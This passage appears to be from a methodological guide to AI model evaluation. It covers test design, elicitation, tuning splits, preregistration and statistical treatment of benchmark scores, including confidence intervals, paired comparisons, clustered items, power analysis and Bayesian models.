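| Construct | Working out journey times from a timetable in the prompt; knowing timetables by heart doesn't count |
| Items | 300 questions picked at random from last year's enquiries |
| Scoring rule | Correct if the time is right to the minute, in any wording |
| Refusals | Count as wrong, and report how many there were |
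| Failed calls | Retry server errors up to three times; if an item still fails, leave it out for both models and list it; count replies slower than a minute as wrong |
| Trials | Five per item, averaged |

The construct needs a definition precise enough to test, including what it leaves out. The Network also asks evaluators to look for separate skills within it. A model could fail the railway's test because it misreads timetables or because it can't subtract times, and a few items on each skill alone would show which. (Whether a test really measures its construct is a larger question, and a good definition doesn't settle it.)

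If the evaluator uses an existing benchmark, the Network recommends reading some of the items and writing down what the benchmark should measure. The items also have to be hard enough, because if both models get 98%, the test can't help the railway choose.

Evaluators need to think about scoring before they write a rule for it. The Network warns that choosing to grade automatically can lead them to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. The railway might care whether its chatbot is polite to someone who has missed the last train, but a number of minutes in its answer is much easier to check.

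Models sometimes refuse to answer because of safeguards that developers add to prevent harmful use. A refusal is as useless to a passenger as a wrong answer, so the railway scores them the same. That rule would be misleading in a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack. A model that refused everything would score zero, but it could still give a lot of help to an attacker who got past the safeguards. The Network therefore asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, and to justify the choice.

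There is less guidance on failed calls. The Network tells evaluators to document problems, consider rerunning the affected parts and record what they did. Carro and colleagues tell them to record error messages and later remove incomplete, duplicated or corrupted records. Neither document gives a rule for retries, or for what to do when the retries run out. This gap matters because the treatment of timeouts alone can move a score by several points. Timeouts may also be more common on hard questions, because models write longer replies to them, so excluding timeouts could remove the hardest part of the test.

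The best time limit also depends on the purpose of the test. A passenger won't wait five minutes for an answer, so the railway can reasonably set a limit of one minute. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can solve the problem at all should allow much longer.

Evaluators should also fix the number of trials in advance. An evaluator who stops after a good first run but repeats a disappointing one will report scores that are too high on average, even unintentionally. The Network suggests balancing the number of trials against the budget and starting with a small run to catch expensive mistakes. It recommends choosing the number of items by power analysis, which calculates how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

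### Why evaluators tune at all

Evaluators who had to keep their first prompt would often underestimate the model. Lettered answer options, for example, caused GPT-NeoX-20B to be underestimated. A model may also misread an ambiguous instruction, refuse a harmless question because of one alarming word, or run at a default reasoning effort that is too low for the task.

Elicitation is the work of finding and removing such obstacles. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where underestimating a model does more harm than overestimating it. If a clumsy prompt fails to get a working cyberattack out of a model, that is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could get. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says it is essential to elicit a model's full capabilities as far as possible, to judge the risk and whether existing protections are sufficient. The institute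 also asked for regular technical discussions with the developer's staff, who know which elicitation techniques work on their model.

The Network describes elicitation as an experimental process in which the evaluator rewrites the instructions, by hand or with a language model, adjusts the layout, or changes settings such as reasoning effort. More reasoning effort generally improves performance but costs more, and how much it helps depends on the subject. The evaluator should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, along with the settings they discarded.

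When evaluators try ten prompts, some may score higher because they help the model understand the task, and others only because they happen to suit the test items. Fitting a procedure to the quirks of particular items is called overfitting. The Network counts tuning on the items used for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

### Splitting the items

The solution is to tune on some items and report the score on others. The Network recommends three separate sets:

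- The exploratory set has about 2 to 5 items. The evaluator tries things out on them by hand and reads the replies closely.
- The tuning set has 70 to 80% of the items. The evaluator uses it to compare prompts and settings.
- The evaluation set has the remaining 20 to 30%. The evaluator doesn't look at it until the tuning is finished, and uses it only for the final score.

The railway could divide its 300 questions into groups of 4, 221 and 75. If its evaluator tries ten prompts on the 221 tuning questions and picks the one that scores highest, luck will inflate that prompt's score on those questions. The prompt's score on the group of 75 won't have this bias, because the evaluator didn't use those questions to choose it.

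This works only if the evaluator uses the evaluation set once. If the evaluator dislikes the score, changes the prompt and tests again, the evaluation set has become a second tuning set.

The sets also have to be separate in content. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes work from Google DeepMind that found 740 approximate duplicates in MMLU, 212 of them exact. One pair differed only in the phrases "price ceiling" and "price floor". A random split would separate many such pairs, so an evaluator should look for duplicates first and keep them in the same set.

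In a footnote, the Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator with 10,000 items might need only a few hundred for tuning and could keep the rest for a more precise final score. The percentages work badly for a small benchmark. AIME'24 has 30 questions, so the evaluation set would have six to nine, and one lucky answer would move the score by more than ten points. It would be better to tune on similar questions, such as those from earlier years of the same competition, and keep all 30 for the final test.

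The Network has evaluators use the exploratory set partly to check that their results roughly match published scores, in case the provider is running a degraded version of the model. The set is too small for this check. With five items, each answer changes the score by 20 percentage points, so only a large fault would show up. The tuning set is much better suited to it.

### The same prompt or the best prompt

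An evaluator comparing models has to decide whether to tune the prompt for each one. Suppose model A scores 68% and model B 71% with a shared prompt, but A scores 74% and B 72% when each uses its own best prompt. B wins the first comparison and A wins the second, and neither result is a mistake.

The Network separates how models produce answers from how evaluators grade them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and the same judge for every model. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

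Testing every model with the same prompt suits a company that plans to swap one model for another without rewriting its software. It also takes little work and is easy to check. But a shared prompt can favour some models over others, such as the one its writer had in mind. Scores from prompts tuned to each model are more relevant to a company that will spend weeks adapting its prompts, or to an institute that wants to know the most a model could do.

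The result of a tuned comparison partly reflects how hard the evaluator worked on each model. A developer might spend a month on its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's. To limit this problem, evaluators can fix an equal amount of tuning in advance, such as 20 prompts per model on the same tuning items. They can also report both comparisons, which is probably best when they don't know how readers will use the results. The choice may not matter much on simple tests, since Epoch AI found that prompt wording had little effect on a recent reasoning model.

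### Preregistration

Preregistration gives readers some evidence, beyond the evaluator's word, that the decisions came before the results. Researchers write down their aims, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, and put the document somewhere that records the date. The Australian Treasury's *Preregistration and pre-analysis plans* describes how this works for randomised trials of government programmes. Evaluators enter the trial in a public registry before it starts, and they may add a step-by-step analysis plan. The registry time-stamps both.

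Medicine had a similar problem with incentives. Carro and colleagues say that drug developers and researchers frequently buried or played down evidence that drugs didn't work or had side effects, and that most countries now require clinical trial plans to be registered and approved in advance. They report that advance registration and similar practices tend to reduce false positives. It seems reasonable to expect some of the same benefit in AI evaluation, although most of the evidence comes from other fields.

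Under the Network's stricter definition of preregistration, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model they will test. The Network calls this best practice but covers it only in a glossary entry. Carro and colleagues similarly say that *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, recommends preregistration as a gold standard but offers few details on how to do it.

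Few evaluators seem to have adopted preregistration. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch, says that a project called Evaluation Cards checked its preregistration field for 635 benchmarks and found it filled in for 0.0% of them. The pitch seeks funding for a remedy to this problem, and an empty field could mean that a plan existed but nobody recorded it. Still, if preregistration were widespread, some of the fields would have been filled in.

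A time stamp on a registered plan doesn't prove that the plan was written before the test. An evaluator could run the test in private, write a plan that fits the results, and then register it. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback makes this harder. If a reviewer asks for even a small change to the plan, the evaluator can no longer use the finished results as they are. An evaluator who can't publish the plan, perhaps because it describes dangerous questions, could publish a hash of the file and reveal the document later. That would show that nobody had changed the plan after the hash was published, but not that the evaluator wrote it before testing.

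### The steps of PREP-Eval

Carro and colleagues designed PREP-Eval to supply the missing detail. They modelled it on CRISP-DM, a late-1990s step-by-step guide to data-mining projects, and aimed it mainly at small and medium-sized teams. It has six phases, and evaluators can return to an earlier one if they hit a problem.

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluator states the purpose of the project, turns it into technical objectives, and takes stock of the money, staff, access and risks. For the railway, the purpose is to choose a chatbot, and a technical objective is to estimate each model's accuracy within a stated margin.
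2. **Evaluation design.** The evaluator surveys existing methods, chooses one, and gives a better reason for it than popularity. The plan for analysing the data also belongs here, including the metrics and the treatment of uncertainty.
3. **Project plan.** The evaluator draws up a timetable and collects comments on it. Everything written so far then goes to a time-stamped repository, as a public or private preregistration.
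4. **Data collection.** The evaluator checks the set-up, preferably with a small pilot, and documents any changes. The full run follows, and then the cleaning of the data.
5. **Data analysis.** The evaluator looks over the data for unexpected patterns, carries out the planned analysis, and tests its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** The evaluator draws conclusions, notes what went wrong, and decides what to do next. A final report completes the registration and explains every departure from the plan.

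In the fifth phase, the evaluator may adjust the analysis plan after first looking at the data but before running the planned analysis. This allows them to pick whichever method gives the most favorable result. Running the registered analysis first and exploring afterwards would be safer. The original plan stays on file, so readers can at least see that it changed.

Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case. The six include a test of a customer service agent and a search for prompts that make GPT-3 say false things. They show that the protocol can describe many sorts of evaluation and expose what their authors left out, but not how much better an evaluation gets when a team follows the protocol from the beginning.

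### Is it too slow?

Evaluators may object that they don't have time to write a plan before testing. New models come out often, and an outside tester may get only a short period of access before a release. A plan written for earlier models may also be wrong for newer ones, and a team that has publicly committed to a plan may be reluctant to change it.

Carro and colleagues reply that preregistration mostly means doing the same work earlier. Someone has to decide on the analysis eventually, and it is better to discover that there are too few items before paying for the run. They also report that UK AISI uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations. This is plausible for an institute that tests one model after another, since it can write the plan while waiting for access and reuse much of it next time, but a team doing a single evaluation would save less.

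They accept that the protocol is a poor fit for evaluations on very short timelines, purely exploratory work, and routine tests whose methods are already settled. In AI, the exception for short timelines could exempt a large share of evaluations. But even a team with two days could write down the seven decisions in the railway's table, which would take perhaps an hour and prevent most of the problems described here.

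Evaluators who preregister a plan may still depart from it, as long as they say so and explain why. For example, if the railway's evaluator has to correct a scoring bug during the final run, the report can give both models' scores before and after the correction.

Some changes would be harder to defend, such as switching from the average of five trials to counting an item as right when any of the five succeeded. That switch could raise the score a great deal, as in the four-item example. The evaluator would need to record in the log whether they had already seen the results, and give the scores under both rules. They could still switch for a bad reason, but readers would have the score under the original rule.

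## How to state sampling uncertainty

A plan stops an evaluator from picking the luckiest result, but chance still affects the result it produces. The railway's evaluator drew 300 questions at random from last year's enquiries, and another draw would have been slightly easier or harder. The models might also have answered the same 300 questions differently on another day. Sampling uncertainty covers both sources of variation, and evaluators usually state it as a range around the score.

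To calculate the range, an evaluator first has to decide what the score is supposed to estimate.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

With most benchmarks, people care about the ability behind the score, and the questions are a sample of the many that someone could have asked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions the exception of driving theory tests that use only questions the authorities have published. Learners need to know the answers to those questions, and it doesn't matter how they would do on others.

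*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) names both targets. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected share of correct answers on the benchmark's own items, and generalized accuracy is its expected share across all items similar to those in the benchmark.

The distinction matters even for models with no randomness. In an example from Wang, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. B's benchmark accuracy is certainly 2 points higher. But if each model would answer about half of all such questions correctly, its score will typically vary by about 5 points from one set of 100 to the next, so A could easily score higher than B on another set.

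Generalized accuracy is usually the more useful target, but it is vaguer. For the railway, "similar items" has a clear meaning because the evaluator drew the questions from a list of enquiries. The 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond were not drawn from a list, so the similar items are the questions that the same authors might have written and kept. An interval for generalized accuracy treats the 198 actual questions as a random sample of those possible questions.

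### Calculating the standard error

The standard error is roughly how far a score typically falls from the true value. In a large sample, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

Suppose a benchmark has n items and the model is run for K trials on each. Let pᵢ be the model's probability of getting item i right, and let mᵢ be the share of its K trials on item i that were correct.

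Benchmark accuracy: SE² = (1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K

Generalized accuracy: SE² = Var(mᵢ)/n

The uncertainty formula for benchmark accuracy counts only the random variation in the model's answers to each item, so an item that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the sum. The formula for generalized accuracy measures how much the items' average scores differ from each other. It therefore covers both differences in item difficulty and random variation between trials.

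For example, a benchmark might have 200 items, with five trials each. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly and a 50% chance on each of the other 100, its expected score is 70%.

- For benchmark accuracy, the sum is 100 × 0.09/5 + 100 × 0.25/5 = 6.8. Dividing by 200² gives 0.00017, and the square root is 0.013, or 1.3 points.
- For generalized accuracy, the variance of the item averages is 0.04 from the difference in difficulty plus 0.034 from luck in the trials. Dividing 0.074 by 200 gives 0.00037, and the square root is 0.019, or 1.9 points.

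If the evaluator runs only one trial per item, the simpler formula √(score × (1 − score)/n) gives the standard error for generalized accuracy. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The table shows how more trials would change the standard error.

| Trials per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
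| 2 | 2.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 points |

With enough trials, an evaluator can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like. But the standard error for generalized accuracy never falls below 1.4 points, because more trials don't add new items.

Nobody knows the true chances pᵢ, so the evaluator can use the observed shares mᵢ instead and divide by K − 1 rather than K, since a few trials tend to understate how much the answers vary. This doesn't work with a single trial per item, because measuring variation takes at least two answers.

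Evaluators can easily use the wrong formula. With 200 items and five trials per item, an evaluator might treat the 1,000 answers as separate items and get a standard error of 1.4 points. That is too small for generalized accuracy, because five answers to one question provide less information than answers to five questions. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, describes the opposite error on GPQA-Diamond, where the simple formula gave much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. NIST adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evaluators should state which one they mean.

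### When more trials help

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought many of these methods to language model evaluation. Miller, who works at Anthropic, criticized the tendency to bold the highest score without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. The paper treats benchmark items as a sample from a much larger, unseen population, so its standard errors are for generalized accuracy.

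Miller calculates how much extra trials would reduce the variance (the squared standard error) if the model's chance of answering correctly were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Running two trials per item instead of one would cut the variance by a third, four would cut it by half, and no number could cut it by more than two thirds.

An evaluator who has more items available should usually add items rather than repeat trials. In the 200-item example, 1,000 answers gave a standard error of 1.9 points. One answer to each of 1,000 different items, half of them easy and half hard, would reduce it to 1.4. But most benchmarks have a fixed number of items, so extra trials are the only way to make their scores more precise.

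Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make answers vary less, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Suppose the model's chances of answering correctly on a true-or-false test are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below a half becomes 0. With one trial per item, the standard error is the same at either temperature. Running many trials per item would cut the variance by two thirds at the normal temperature, but would only repeat the same answers at temperature zero. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the expected score, which would rise from 67% to 75% if the chances were spread evenly from one third to 1.

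When a model answers with a single token and its token probabilities are available, it is better to score each item by the probability of the correct answer. This removes the randomness from sampling answers, but it doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

### Small benchmarks

The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government website, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, giving a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

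The simple formula doesn't give those numbers. It gives a standard error of 3.8 points and an interval from 76% to 90%. The post's figures match a Wilson interval, which for a score s on n items is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the observed score. For a 95% interval, that means every accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the score, where the standard error is calculated from that accuracy. Suppose a model scores 83% on 100 questions. If its true accuracy were 75%, the standard error would be 4.3 points and the score would be 1.8 standard errors too high, so the interval includes 75%. If its true accuracy were 90%, the standard error would be 3 points and the score would be 2.3 standard errors too low, so the interval excludes 90%. The simple formula wrongly excludes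 75% and includes 90% because it uses the same standard error, 3.8 points, for every candidate accuracy.

If someone repeats an evaluation with different but similar questions, the new score falls inside the original 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because the second set of questions adds its own sampling error. The post's description of the interval as the range of scores to expect from such a repeat is therefore close but not exact.

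The simple formula that Miller recommended depends on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, replied that many important benchmarks are too small for the theorem to hold. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%.

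Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples at random from the existing results, also produced intervals that missed the true accuracy too often. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which did well even on much smaller benchmarks.

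Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, came to a similar view after a larger set of simulations. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The accompanying software, evalstats, gives no statistics below 15 items.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula works for benchmarks with thousands of items. At 100 items, the ends of the interval move by a point or two, which will rarely change a decision. The problem is serious for benchmarks of 10 or 20 items and for scores near 0% or 100%. Still, the Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single score with one trial per item. (It needs adapting when there are several trials, because the item averages are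 no longer simply right or wrong.)

### Comparing two models

The Network's post then considers a second model, which gets 87 of the 100 questions right. It warns that the two models' confidence intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to believe the second model is better.

If two models score 83% and 87% on 100 questions, their 95% confidence intervals are 74% to 89% and 79% to 92%. Even if the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more questions, this would be weak evidence that it is better. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, all four would favor the same model one time in eight.

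But overlapping intervals are a poor test in general. Let both models answer the same 1,000 questions and again score 83% and 87%.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 800 | 30 |
| **Model A wrong** | 70 | 100 |

The separate intervals are 80.5% to 85.2% for A and 84.8% to 88.9% for B. They overlap, so a reader following the Network's advice might call the result a tie.

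A paired comparison looks at the difference on each question instead. That difference is +1 on the 70 questions that only B got right, −1 on the 30 that only A got right, and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.04, and its standard error is

√((0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04²)/1000) = 0.0099

B leads by 4 ± 1.9 points, so the interval for the difference (2.1 to 5.9 points) excludes zero.

The overlap test fails for two reasons. First, it effectively adds the two margins of error, 2.3 and 2.1 points, and requires a gap of 4.4 points, but it is unlikely that A was unlucky and B was lucky by the full margin at the same time. Even if the models had answered different questions, the margin for the difference would be √(2.3² + 2.1²), or 3.1 points, and a 4-point gap would exceed it. Second, the models answered the same questions, so if the set happened to be easy, it was easy for both, and this cancels out of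 the difference.

If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the models' scores almost certainly differ by more than chance. If they overlap, the evaluator needs to calculate the difference. As Arawjo says, reading overlapping error bars by eye "does not answer the question".

Outsiders can do a paired comparison only if they have each model's result on each item. Miller therefore suggests that evaluators publish the paired differences with their standard errors. Readers who have only the scores can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The rule is that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. In the 1,000-question example, the rule gives 1.1 or 1.2 points, and the true figure is 1.0.

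Pairing works even better with repeated trials, because it removes much of the luck in the choice of questions and leaves mostly luck in the answers, which averaging reduces. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that score around 50% with one trial each have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

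For benchmarks with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired right-or-wrong results. It adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements before calculating the difference, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when disagreements are few. In Arawjo's simulations, it was much faster than the Bayesian paired method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed, and more reliable in the worst cases.

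An evaluator who compares many models will find some differences by chance. Arawjo gives the example of 8 models with 5 prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs of combinations to compare. If all 40 were equally good, about 39 pairs would still look different at the usual 5% level. Standard corrections widen the intervals to allow for this, and an evaluator should use one before declaring a winner from a long leaderboard.

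### Items that belong together

The formulas so far assume that each item is drawn independently. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong.

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The clustered standard error starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

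SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two items, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the model tends to get both items right or both wrong, the terms are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated the clustered standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it was 10% larger than the ordinary standard error. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in several languages, it was almost twice as large. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times as large.

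Accounting for clustering and pairing can change whether one model's lead over another is statistically significant. In a made-up example of Miller's, one model leads another on MGSM by 78.0% to 75.3%. If the 2,500 items were independent, each score would have a standard error of 0.9 points, and the 2.7-point gap would be just significant. With clustering and pairing taken into account, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

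Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small benchmarks from GSM-Symbolic, which contains several versions of each school mathematics problem, made by changing details in a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were the same width in both cases, and with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

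A formula from survey sampling predicts this well. If each cluster has m items, and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For GSM-Symbolic, the correlation ρ between problems from the same template was about 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. The standard error is √7.7, or 2.8, times larger, rising from the 3.4 points calculated by assuming independence to 9.4.

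The effect is much smaller in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.04 there. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

An evaluator with only a few clusters can't estimate ρ reliably from their own results. Tasks from a single project, for example, can't show how much projects differ. Qiu tried a bootstrap that redraws whole projects, and with one project its intervals never contained the true score. Taking ρ from other systems' published results on the same benchmark worked much better, and ten earlier submissions were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. The same correction was not reliable for pass@16, where a model needs only one success in 16 attempts. Its 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 76% of the time.

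Ignoring clusters of related items is a much bigger problem than using the simple formula instead of Wilson's. At 100 items, the simple formula's intervals contain the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Ignoring ten large clusters lowers that figure to about 50%. An evaluator with limited time should look for related items first.

### How many items are enough

Power analysis works backwards from the difference that an evaluator wants to detect. For a paired comparison, the number of items is

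n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

where δ is the difference and v is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

With one trial per item, v depends mainly on how often exactly one of the two models is right.

| Difference to detect | Items needed if models disagree on 10% | Items needed if models disagree on 30% |
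|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 115 | 360 |
| 4 points | 480 | 1,460 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 5,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 23,500 |

Halving the smallest difference an evaluation can reliably detect takes about four times as many items. The railway set aside 75 questions for its final score. If the two chatbots disagree on 20% of them and each answers every question once, the railway could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points. With all 300 questions, it could detect a gap of about 7 points. Repeated trials would help somewhat, but the railway would need more questions to detect a 5-point gap.

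Miller gives an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The arithmetic contains a slip, and the correct number is 727. Miller assumes that each model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, and that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's chances then have a variance of 1/12, so v, the variance of the difference between the models, is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. The paper uses 1/9. The example also assumes that the evaluator knows each model's exact chance on every item. With a single answer per item, randomness in the answers adds 1/3 to v, and the number of items needed rises to about 3,600. So 1,000 items may be far too few unless the evaluator runs several trials per item.

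Many published comparisons fall short of this. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) cites an industry analysis that applied Miller's methods to MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K and found that many reported gaps were smaller than the benchmark's own noise. (If a single LLM judge does the grading, its errors will remain however many items there are.)

### Mixed models

Evaluators can get more out of the same answers if they are willing to assume more about how the answers come about. NIST AI 800-3 recommends generalized linear mixed models for this. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability a, each item has a difficulty d, and the chance p of a right answer follows from

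log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 2. The software estimates the abilities from the data and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. It can then estimate generalized accuracy by averaging over the whole curve, including difficulties that no item in the benchmark has.

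Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the ordinary averages, but the intervals were narrower.

The narrower intervals depend on the mixed model's assumptions. The simple version assumes that each item is equally hard for every language model, which would be false if one developer had trained its model on some of the items. It also assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve, which they may not, for example if a benchmark mixes very easy items with nearly impossible ones. NIST acknowledges that mixed models require more assumptions than simple averages do, but points out that they also offer some ways to check those assumptions. An evaluator could reasonably report intervals from both methods and investigate if they disagree.

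The statistical models also provide information that an average leaves out. In GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted how hard the questions were for these models. An item with an extreme estimated difficulty is worth checking because its answer key may be wrong.

Evaluators who run each question several times can separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about simple tables of data, the models tended to get the same questions right every time. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid, they were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less from each other. To get a more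 precise score, an evaluator would do better to add questions to "Penguins in a Table" and trials per question to "Formal Fallacies".

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software package from UK AISI for evaluations with several layers, such as repeated trials of each item, with items grouped into subjects and subjects into broader domains. The method is designed to give usable estimates even when an evaluation has fewer than 20 results. Such small samples are common with agents because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

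The software mainly uses partial pooling. If a model has answered 500 questions on algebra and only 8 on geometry, the software moves the geometry estimate towards the model's results in other subjects, and moves it further when there are fewer geometry answers. This usually makes the estimates more stable, but it could hide a real weakness in geometry.

The method is Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a prior, the range of values considered plausible before seeing the data. The software combines the prior with the results to get a posterior, the updated range of plausible values. A 95% interval from the posterior has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior and the model are right. The software finds the posterior by running several random searches, and the evaluator has to check that they agree before trusting the answer.

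Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, but in one example the prior for how much domains differ implies that most domain scores will be within a few percentage points of each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. These domains had 1,257 and 6,768 items, enough for the data to easily outweigh the prior. If each had only 20 items, the prior would have pulled the two estimates much closer together. An evaluator with little data should therefore try several priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

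As with MMLU's subjects, the overall score here depends on the weights. An average over all 8,025 items would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES weights the two domains equally, so its overall score is midway between theirs. An evaluator could also get equal weights by averaging the two domain scores.

For agents, the package offers a statistical model that gives each task its own success rate. Luettgau and colleagues ran several language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, repeating each task ten times. On most tasks, a language model either succeeded every time or failed every time, and the statistical model with separate success rates predicted the results best. If half the tasks always succeeded and half always failed, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be 3.9 points. An evaluator who treated the 1,650 attempts as independent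 would get 1.2 points.

HiBayES treats two models as different if their intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. If the intervals overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. The rule for equivalence is unsafe, since an interval can be wide simply because there is little data. For example, if model A gets 830 of 1,000 items right and model B gets 16 of 20, A's interval of about 81% to 85% lies inside B's interval of about 58% to 92%, yet B could be far better or far worse than A. It would be safer to calculate the posterior for the difference, and to call the models equivalent only if that posterior lies within a margin chosen beforehand.

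Luettgau and colleagues also criticise Miller's methods for relying on large samples and assumptions that evaluation data often don't meet. This is fair for small agent benchmarks. Some of their other complaints are weaker, such as the objection that a paired test can't compare 1,257 coding items with 6,768 reasoning items. There is nothing to pair between those two sets, and an ordinary two-sample test can handle unequal numbers.

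Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, call Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because statisticians have had models for this kind of data for decades. They asked each of three models 25 questions about the programming language R, putting each question three times. Answers could be incorrect, partly correct or correct. A mixed model can handle these three grades, unlike the simple formula for right-or-wrong answers.

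Two analyses of the same 25 questions compared Claude 4 Sonnet with GPT 4.1. The Bayesian analysis gave a 92.1% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet was better. The conventional analysis gave a p-value of 0.156, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, that is not significant. The two results contain almost the same information, although the first sounds much stronger. Halving the p-value and subtracting it from 1 gives 92.2%, which is close to the Bayesian figure because the priors were vague and added little to the data. The Bayesian result is easier to understand, but 25 questions are too few to be confident about which model is better.

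## Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval shows how far a score might move if the evaluator drew new items or ran new trials. It doesn't cover faults that would affect every draw in the same way. Suppose a model answers 80% of the railway's questions correctly, but the scoring rule rejects one right answer in ten because the model wrote it in hours and minutes. The expected score is then 72%. With 50 items, a score of 72% has a 95% interval from 58% to 83%, which includes the true accuracy of 80%. With 10,000 items, the interval narrows to between 71% and 73% and excludes the true accuracy.

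Statisticians call the luck of the draw random error, and a fault like the one in the scoring rule systematic error, or bias. They combine as follows:

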